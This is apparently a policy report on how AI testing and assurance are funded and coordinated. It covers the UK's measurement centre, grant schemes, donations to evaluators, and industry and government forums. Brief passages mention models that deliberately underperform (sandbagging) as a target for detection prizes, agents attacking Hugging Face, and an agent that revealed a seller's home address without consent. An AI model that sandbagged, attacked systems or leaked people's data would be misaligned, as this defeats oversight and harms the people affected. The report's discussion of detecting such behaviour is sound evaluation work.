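1. Set up a centre of excellence that helps people create new testing and evaluation tools faster.
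2. Research good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems.
3. Help companies develop, validate and verify new assurance products and services.
4. Coordinate the sharing of knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners.

DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, citing technical reasons and a lack of reasonable alternatives. That justification is fairly convincing for work on uncertainty and agreement between laboratories, since Britain has only one national metrology institute. It is less convincing for research on highly capable systems, because AISI, universities and several specialist firms also do such research.

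The contract may also leave little money for anyone else. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre forms part of it. If the whole contract comes out of the £11 million, about £500,000 remains before value-added tax, which brings the contract to £12.6 million. An open round of £500,000 would be about the size of the government's earlier competition on auditing for bias.

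Ministers have not made this clear. Narayan's answer to Parliament on 10 March (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) listed the fund and the centre separately, which could mean that they have separate budgets. A week earlier, Lloyd of Effra (*New Businesses*, 2026) answered a question about support for innovation in AI assurance and security by mentioning the centre and a separate fund of up to £500 million for British AI companies, but not a grant round. A spring round could still have followed both answers.

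techUK's *One year on* (2026) is more telling. This programme for an event that the technology trade association held on 28 September invited participants to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". For its official launch of the centre on 10 November, NPL promised information about "future funding and support opportunities". There was still no public sign of an open round by early December, so the round promised for spring appears not to have taken place. NPL may yet pass some of its money on to other organisations, but it would then have much of the control over which projects get funded.

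### What the centre has produced

The centre's main public output so far is a call for evidence, which opened in September 2026 and closed on 9 October. NPL will use the answers to help decide which testing problems to tackle first. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) explains that NPL wanted to hear from buyers and regulators as well as assurance firms. The questions covered what people couldn't currently test, what prevented them and where public support would help.

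Consulting people before choosing a problem is sensible, especially when one institute controls most of the budget, but the consultation did not end until 13 months after the government announced the fund. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in that time.

The programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included talks on measurement protocols, which are written procedures that another laboratory can follow. These could be very useful to the national institutes whose joint tests varied widely in who ran them and how. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), also published by NPL, summarises a meeting held in October 2025, before the contract began, so it probably should not be counted as the centre's work.

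No finished test or tool has appeared, which is not surprising eight months into a four-year contract. The contract's performance targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total. These targets are modest for a budget of about £2.6 million a year, and NPL could meet them even if nobody used the results. A better target would be the number of independent laboratories that have adopted one of the centre's methods and got results that agree.

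The centre's tasks also don't address one of the problems that led to the fund, which is that assurers can't see how developers build their systems. None of the four gives NPL, or the firms it helps, access to an unreleased model. AISI has such access, so the centre's work on frontier systems may depend heavily on how closely the centre and AISI cooperate.

### Grants and prizes

The government has used grant challenges, in which a funder describes a problem and researchers compete for money to solve it. In 2024 DSIT ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition on auditing for bias. It funded four teams working on healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education, and encouraged them to cooperate with regulators. The average award was a little over £125,000. The teams finished in March 2025 and made their solutions public, so other assurers can use them for free. The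 roadmap doesn't mention any organisation that has done so.

AISI's Challenge Fund is about ten times as large and deals more directly with the problems of frontier AI. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, on topics such as preventing misuse and keeping autonomous systems under human oversight. That is enough for at least 25 projects. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* adds that AISI promised a decision within 12 weeks of each application.

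A £200,000 grant is enough for a small team to try out an idea, but not for every kind of test. Paying professionals to attempt the suite of 50 week-long tasks in the earlier example alone would cost $400,000. A cap of this size favours projects that need cleverness more than data, such as a new way to analyse a model's activations.

Governments can act in less than 12 weeks. The Sovereign AI Fund promised to assess initial applications to its *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* within three working days. According to the grants database Granted AI, the programme's six focus areas included "AI Trust Integrity and Assurance". Applicants who passed this stage still had to submit a full proposal and wait for an investment committee's decision.

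A grant funds work whether or not it succeeds. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want the government to spend £50 million on payments that depend on results. These could include prizes, milestone payments, and promises to buy a product once it meets a stated standard. They suggest, for example, a £10 million prize for a way to prove facts about a model, such as that its training data contains no sensitive information, without exposing the model.

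A prize needs a goal that a judge can check. For sandbagging, the organisers could prepare some models that deliberately underperform and some that don't, and pay for a method that catches 90% of the first group and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the second. AISI's blind exercise in December 2025 was a small version of this test without a prize. Small organisations can't afford to work for two years in the hope of winning, so milestone payments would suit them better.

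### Donations

Philanthropists have given evaluators much more than the UK's fund has. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, several times the UK fund's £11 million. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) describes its previous big award, about $17 million from a $38 million project with RAND, a US research organisation.

METR will use the new money to study autonomous capabilities and self-improving AI, test companies' monitoring, assess risks and investigate incidents. It chooses its own questions within this programme and can change a project when a new model makes the old plan pointless. Donations have already supported the time-horizon tests and the Frontier Risk Report. METR publishes many of its findings but doesn't sell evaluations to frontier developers, so a new method becomes a lasting service only if METR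 keeps running it or another assessor adopts it.

Donors influence which methods get developed, because they choose which organisations to support. METR has a long list of donors, including foundations, AISI and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Other evaluators depend more on a few funders. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that also supports the auditing institute AVERI. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding evaluation, several organisations would lose support at once.

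Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from people who work at AI companies. METR's co-founder Beth Barnes once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, though not senior decision-makers. METR now refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. AVERI accepts donations from AI company staff below executive level. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, describing these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

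METR's rule is safer for an organisation that judges the companies, because their employees often hold shares in them. But it could become expensive, because if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, their staff may be among the richest people who care about AI safety.

By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to employ 14 people for two years. It works on standards and policy for auditing, and Brundage said it didn't intend to carry out audits itself. Its work so far includes the proposal for AI Assurance Levels and the double-blind test of a Google model. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to turn such ideas into services. One of AVERI's donors, the insurance start-up AIUC, could benefit directly if auditing becomes common.

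### Money from the developers

When several developers pool their money, the researchers they fund depend less on any one company they may criticise. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for independent research, including new evaluations. No single company controls a fund like this, but the contributors can together decide how large it is and whether it continues.

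A compulsory levy on frontier developers would need legislation, but it would provide steady funding that doesn't depend on a donor's favour or a client's permission. The US Congress did something similar after the Enron scandal, when it created a regulator for company auditors and funded it with fees from listed companies, mostly in proportion to their market value. A company that dislikes an inspection can't reduce its fee in response.

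A single company can pay for a new test much more quickly. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write 300 problems for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI needed a hard test, and its money let Epoch recruit mathematicians. But OpenAI owns those problems and had access to most of the solutions, so outsiders had to trust that it didn't train on them. Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a check. Anthropic's investment with Accenture is far larger, but it is meant mainly to expand capacity to run evaluations.

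The models differ most in who controls the question and what happens after the first version works.

| Source of money | Who sets the question | Who controls the tool | How fast money moves | How it becomes a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National centre (NPL, £10.5 million) | NPL, after consulting the sector | The contract notice doesn't say | Seven months from the fund's announcement to the start of the contract | NPL helps companies develop and validate products |
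| Grant challenge (DSIT's bias competition, over £500,000) | The government | Anyone can use the published solutions | AISI's similar fund promised decisions within 12 weeks | The teams have to find users |
| Philanthropy (METR, $71 million in commitments) | METR, among topics donors will support | METR | Six months to raise the commitments | METR runs the tests itself, or others adopt them |
| Pooled industry fund (AI Safety Fund, over $10 million) | The fund's managers | Depends on the grant | Slower to set up, because several companies must agree | Researchers have to find users |
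| One company (OpenAI and FrontierMath) | The company and the evaluator it hires | OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned | As soon as the two agree | The company is the first customer |

### From a prototype to something people buy

A prototype may work well for the researchers who built it and still be useless to anyone else. To turn it into a service, somebody has to write instructions, check that other teams get the same results, keep the test questions secret, answer customers' questions and update the test for each new generation of models. If a £200,000 grant pays for developing a test and each update costs £50,000, four new generations in a year would cost as much as the original research.

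Short grants rarely cover the upkeep of evaluations. The Fairness Innovation Challenge ended when the teams had built their solutions. The Sovereign AI scheme excludes routine operating costs, according to Granted AI. That rule is reasonable for a laboratory instrument that will last ten years, but a frontier evaluation may be worthless within a year if nobody updates it. Funders could set aside part of each grant for updates and release it only if other assessors are using the test.

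An established firm can also buy the expertise. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte acquired Gryphon Scientific, a small company that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for chemical and biological dangers. Deloitte already had clients and a sales team, which a small scientific company would take years to build. But the buyer then decides whether others can still use the methods and which clients the scientists work for.

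Free public software lowers the cost of starting a firm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to keep supporting AISI's Inspect so that it can become an industry standard. They also want the government to create demand through its own purchasing. AISI would help define what an assessor of AI in critical infrastructure must be able to do, and UKAS would certify firms that met the requirements. Government departments could then choose from a list of qualified suppliers.

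This would do more for a new firm than another small research grant, because a dependable customer also pays for upkeep. But the requirements would have to change as the science advances, or departments would keep buying obsolete tests. The firms would also mostly learn to assess systems the government uses, which is different from testing an unreleased frontier model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should concentrate on work others can't do. AISI already funds research through its Challenge Fund and is one of METR's donors, so the practical question is how much more it should fund. Choosing good projects requires people who know which tests fail on the newest models, and reading applications would leave them less time to run tests. NPL could handle the grants and contracts while AISI staff advise on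 the problems and try the best prototypes on models their developers can't access.

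## Forums that link developers, assurers and researchers

Forums bring developers, assurers and researchers together on a lasting basis to try to help assurance firms learn what kind of system they will have to test next year. The National Physical Laboratory can pay a firm to develop a test, and Anthropic can pay Accenture to run one, but these payments don't help other assurance firms learn this.

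A forum can give assessors time to prepare for new kinds of systems. Suppose a developer expects its next agents to run for weeks and leave notes for one another. A developer that hires one assessor will probably explain this in confidence, a few weeks before the release. If it told a forum a year ahead, ten assessors could start building tests for agents that share notes, and they could agree on what counts as a failure before any of them had results to defend. A forum can also introduce a small firm with a good method to a hospital that needs it, and it can help methods spread, which grants do badly. The winners of DSIT's bias competition published their solutions, but a team that has finished its project has little reason to teach others to use the result.

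The UK government made a similar argument in its roadmap, blaming slow innovation partly on the lack of such forums and on how little assurers see of systems in development. The roadmap's section on "establishing a new forum for multi-stakeholder collaboration" announces the £11 million fund but describes no forum. A fund can make its grantees work together, but they may stop when the money runs out.

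### Who takes part

Five existing bodies do some of this work.

| Forum | Who takes part | Who runs it and pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Assurance Consortium | Professional bodies, industry and standards organisations | BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it with support from DSIT |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | Members pay fees and their representatives sit on its board |
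| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluation organisations | Evaluators run it; its September letter gives no details of funding |
| AI Verify Foundation | About 200 member organisations | It is a subsidiary of a Singapore government agency |
| International network of AI institutes | Ten government institutes | Their governments |

Frontier developers, evaluators and governments each have their own forum. The British and Singaporean bodies bring together different professions, but neither concentrates on frontier models. So none of the five forums is an obvious place for the conversation proposed in the roadmap, in which developers tell assurers what is coming.

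The UK consortium launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. The trade association techUK leads an Industry Advisory Group for companies that build, buy and deploy AI (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). In its first year the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance jobs require, and map the information that assurers need from their clients.

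The information map could help researchers, because a developer is more likely to share information if the sector has agreed that assurers need it. The other two tasks aim to build a profession. techUK assigns innovation and measurement to the National Physical Laboratory and AISI, so the consortium is not really the research forum that the roadmap found missing.

Industry also has a clearer place in the consortium than the public does. When the government published the roadmap, BCS described a consortium of "professional bodies, civil society and industry", but a list further down the same page omitted civil society. BCS has its own interest in the work, because it would be a natural candidate to run any certification scheme that follows. It campaigned for registration of assurance professionals and already offers a certificate in building AI ethically. The same experience makes it a sensible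 choice of chair. There is little to judge the consortium by until its first year ends in June 2027.

### What developers and evaluators want from outside assessment

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It is a non-profit association that does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its main contribution to this subject is *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report from August 2025 that sorts outside assessments by purpose.

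Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun tests on which a model scored just below a danger threshold, review whether a biology test measures more than textbook knowledge, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method, such as METR's own tasks or an attack on the safeguards. If both methods agree, the claim is better supported. Supplementation means providing skills or staff the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test for internal use.

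The distinction is useful because companies often announce that they worked with third parties, but if a third party only supplemented the internal team, nobody outside has checked the company's conclusions. A system card could state the purpose of each outside assessment in one word.

The developers' forum and the evaluators' forum disagree about how these assessments should work.

| Issue | Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026 |
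|---|---|---|
| Access | The minimum information necessary, with model weights and training data protected | The same as a senior employee doing a comparable assessment, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties |
| Timing and depth | The developer decides, depending on the model, the risk and the assessor | Evaluators work inside the company |
| Audience | Mainly the developer; rules for sharing findings more widely are future work | The company's board and the public, after time-limited redactions |
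| Insiders as assessors | Staff who are sufficiently independent of the safety testing teams can do open-ended assessments | Developers may not own or govern the evaluator |

The positions differ partly because the developers were writing a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and mostly about tests of individual models, while the evaluators were writing about permanent teams inside companies. Each position also serves the interests of the people who hold it, since developers suffer most of the harm from a leak and evaluators take the blame for what they miss.

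The developers' forum reasonably wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and METR's near misses in 2026 support that demand. Its position on publication is harder to defend, because a company can protect its weights without keeping the assessor's verdict secret.

The Frontier Model Forum presents its report as a description of practices its members use or have considered, and acknowledges that they often differ in their aims and methods. Anthropic, a founding member, now gives METR much more than the minimum in the report, which suggests that the report describes what every member could accept rather than what the most willing member would. The report sets no requirements, so nobody can check whether a member has complied with it.

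The evaluators' main product, AEF-1, is easier to check. It is a standard for the terms of an evaluation, and the AI Evaluator Forum links to work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as examples of early adoption. All three are evaluators, which is a narrow range of adopters. METR's example, the Frontier Risk Report, covered four developers, so the standard has at least featured in work with the companies it is meant to restrain. Adoption is also different from compliance, as Adan and colleagues found when they looked for the standard's minimum conditions in evaluations with African partners.

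### What ten governments could agree on

The international network's joint tests of models and agents gave evaluators data on how settings and judges change a score. Its written agreements are much less substantial and cover points that institutes are unlikely to dispute. AISI reports that members agree evaluations need clear objectives and should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable.

In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, published a best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026). It does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results, attack safeguards or test agents, which are most of the problems that make frontier models hard to assess. For agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including a protocol from the nonprofit METR and a document from the US standards agency NIST. Both organisations had evidently made more progress on testing agents than the network's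 ten governments had together.

A narrow document may still be the right choice. Ten institutes might follow a short list of settled practices but ignore an ambitious one, and agents are changing so quickly that advice about them could soon be wrong. Members of the network can also publish on their own, without consensus. France's institute, for example, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by working out which decision a result could affect, which is more useful than another call for clear objectives.

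### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore's pilot is the best-documented attempt to connect assurers with the organisations that need them. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025. By May it had matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, drawn from Singapore and eight other places.

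AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out rules for the applications, the testers and the tests. Each application had to use at least one large language model or similar system and be in use or about to go live, which excluded laboratory demonstrations. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application. Testers had to examine the application itself, not just the underlying model, and technical testing had to come before any review of paperwork or procedures.

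The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. They summarised documents, extracted data, translated, wrote code and answered questions. Twelve served the organisation's own staff and five served people outside it. In twelve of the applications, a person reviewed or controlled what the system did.

Deciding what to test took more work than it might seem. Most deployers cared about accuracy, industry-specific rules and harmful content. Ready-made benchmarks were little help except in testing public-facing applications for harmful content, so the testers usually wrote their own questions for each use. Many also deliberately attacked the systems or simulated unusual cases.

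They relied mainly on people and language models to score the answers. Participants warned that the language models' scores needed careful checking against those of human experts. In the international network's tests of agents later that year, scores from the models used as judges differed from human annotators' scores on up to 41% of tasks, which supported the warning.

The foundation also advised testers to look at the intermediate steps. For example, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from a hospital's guidelines first finds a relevant passage and then writes an answer. If the answer gives the wrong dose, a tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether the chatbot found the wrong passage or misread the right one, so the hospital won't know which part to fix.

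### What followed the pilot

In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for more training, common standards, accreditation of testers and more automation. The foundation acted on several of these requests. In July 2025 it made the pilot a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It also helped turn lessons from the pilot into a starter kit for testing applications, which at first covered false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack.

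A second kit, for agents, came out in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), it draws on the Sandbox and on consultations with more than 20 industry participants. Testers using the kit are meant to examine what an agent does throughout a task. IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent that, while handling a marketplace sale, gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A tester who checked only whether the sale went through could have passed the agent.

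On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation named the first five firms it had accredited: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only particular kinds of test. It does not certify that a system the firm has tested is safe.

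The pilot led to written guidance and an accreditation scheme in under a year and a half. None of the other four forums has so clearly turned shared work into something a buyer can use, but the record has weaknesses.

The pace of testing appears to have slowed. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026 and lists 13 in the latest group. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, counts the 30 from February 2025, so they appear to include the pilot's 17. If so, the scheme tested 17 applications in about four months and only 13 in the following year. The later ones may have been harder, because the foundation looks for Sandbox applications that add to what it already knows.

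The newly accredited firms were also mostly insiders. AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan had tested nine of the 13 applications in the latest group, and people from AIDX and Resaro had called for standards or accreditation after the pilot. Experienced firms should find it easier to qualify, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. But newcomers must now meet criteria that their competitors helped shape, and the foundation expects applicants to commit to doing business in Singapore.

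Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), only the deployer and the tester see how well the applications did. Regulators don't receive the results unless a participant asks to share them and the regulator agrees, and a participant can keep regulators out of the exercise entirely. But participants must publish how they tested, including their metrics, their thresholds for a good result, the difficulties they met and the effort involved.

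This arrangement is a sensible way to spread methods. A bank would be reluctant to volunteer if its regulator might learn of its failures, and other banks can reuse its test without knowing the results. But outsiders cannot compare the methods by how many real faults each one found.

The foundation charges nothing for guidance or introductions. Some testers worked for free in the pilot, presumably hoping to find customers. The Sandbox allows testers to charge. In 2025 the organisers were working on a partial subsidy for deployers, with testing in Singapore as one of the criteria.

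### Why the pilot may not carry over to frontier models

The pilot was designed to exclude the hardest part of frontier assurance, which is that a developer would have to give testers access to the model itself. A hospital that buys a chatbot can let a tester examine it without exposing the underlying model's weights, which the hospital probably doesn't have. Most of the confidential information in such a test belongs to the hospital.

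Matching organisations with testers is also less useful for frontier AI. Thousands of organisations use generative AI, and many don't know a competent tester, so an introduction helps them. But every evaluator already knows the handful of frontier developers. Evaluators lack permission to test those developers' systems, which an introduction doesn't provide.

The publishing rules could carry over more easily. A forum on frontier AI could ask each participant to describe its method, budget, scoring and failures in a common format, while the results went to the developer and a government institute. That would have helped when Irregular's test environments were misconfigured and other evaluators with similar set-ups had to wait for the details.

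A forum could start with retired models, which are less valuable to a thief. A developer could invite several assurance firms to its premises to test last year's model with the filters turned off and with access to the model's internals. The firms would learn to use this access and could compare their findings, though they wouldn't learn much about next year's systems.

### The White House framework that nobody can read

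In August 2026 the White House called in the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, to settle how the government would review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies present agreed to a voluntary framework that the administration doesn't plan to publish. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before its release. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it.

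A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. Nobody has yet shown that any of these developers has lost business, but they can't plan for a rule they haven't seen. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and even companies that work with them are unsure whether they could submit one. Leaving these models out might help some of the companies catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles.

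Some of the secrecy is justified, because developers could train on published test questions, and a detailed test of bioweapons knowledge would partly show a weapon-maker what they need to know. Canada's institute makes an exception for such material even in a paper that argues for maximum transparency. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive biological or cyber datasets and insights into jailbreaks. The June executive order also allows officials to classify the process by which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. The director may rely on intelligence that the agency can't reveal.

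Besides the test questions, the White House withheld which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are and which "trusted partners" get early access to the models. According to Nolan's source, the framework also doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The administration could classify its tests but publish the definitions, the procedure and the list of partners, much as examination boards keep the exam paper secret but publish the syllabus. Whether to publish numerical thresholds is harder to decide, because a developer could train a model to score just below them.

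The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." This slightly overstates the problem, since a secret test can still find a dangerous flaw. But secrecy prevents outsiders from learning from the framework, improving it or checking whether officials apply it evenly, which are the main reasons to have a forum.

### When the largest members write the rules

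OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the Frontier Model Forum's four founders, are planning a new AI standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

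*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Unlike FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it would not answer to a federal regulator. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration.

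The plan would give three companies a great deal of influence over their competitors and critics, because they would help decide which models need assessment and who is qualified to audit them. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear the body will become a barrier to entry and shut open-source developers out of setting the standards.

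The companies' working group discussed Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers and well-known political figures as possible leaders, but had not approached all of them. Advisers like these would bring expertise, but they would not give smaller developers or the public a vote. An evaluator who advised the body that certifies evaluators would also have to manage a conflict of interest.

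A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new body would solve much, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution. The forum's history gives this doubt some support. The forum has the same leading members as the new body, yet in August 2025, about two years after its founding, it was still describing members' practices because no standards existed. The new body might do better if it had the power to refuse certification, but Stan notes that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers.

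### Which design features have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for building a forum around a real system that somebody wants tested. Singapore's pairs had to choose risks, find data and agree on what counted as a good result, so they ran into problems that a committee might not have thought of. The advice to inspect an agent's intermediate steps began as a finding from such work and appeared in a published guide 17 months later. The network's joint tests also support this approach, since evaluators learned more from them than from the network's agreed principles.

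Separating methods from results also has reasonable support, since 17 deployers and their testers produced 17 public case studies under a promise of confidentiality. A permanent host seems to help too. IMDA and its foundation had staff who could act on participants' requests, while the teams in Britain's bias competition dispersed when their funding ended.

The case for including smaller organisations in these forums rests mostly on what happens when they are left out. The White House meeting produced a framework that smaller developers can't read, and the planned standards authority has already made open-source developers suspicious. Neither example proves that a more open forum would write better rules, and the international network suggests that a group can have less to say after adding members.

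All of this evidence is thin. Singapore's results come mainly from the organisation that ran the scheme, which wants it to succeed and says its aim is to help companies adopt AI with confidence. The deployers volunteered, so they were probably more careful than average. Nobody has published a comparison with similar organisations that didn't take part, or shown that the tested applications caused less harm afterwards. None of the five forums has shown that developers told outside assurers about a coming system early enough for the assurers to build a new test.

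Pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers who examined the same system would reach the same result, but the pilot's pairs were not designed to measure how much testers' results differ. The foundation could measure this fairly cheaply by giving two of its accredited firms the same chatbot, keeping them from consulting each other, and publishing how many faults each found and how many they found in common. If AIDX and Resaro each found ten serious faults and only two were the same, a buyer would learn more about the state of AI testing from that result than from either firm's certificate.
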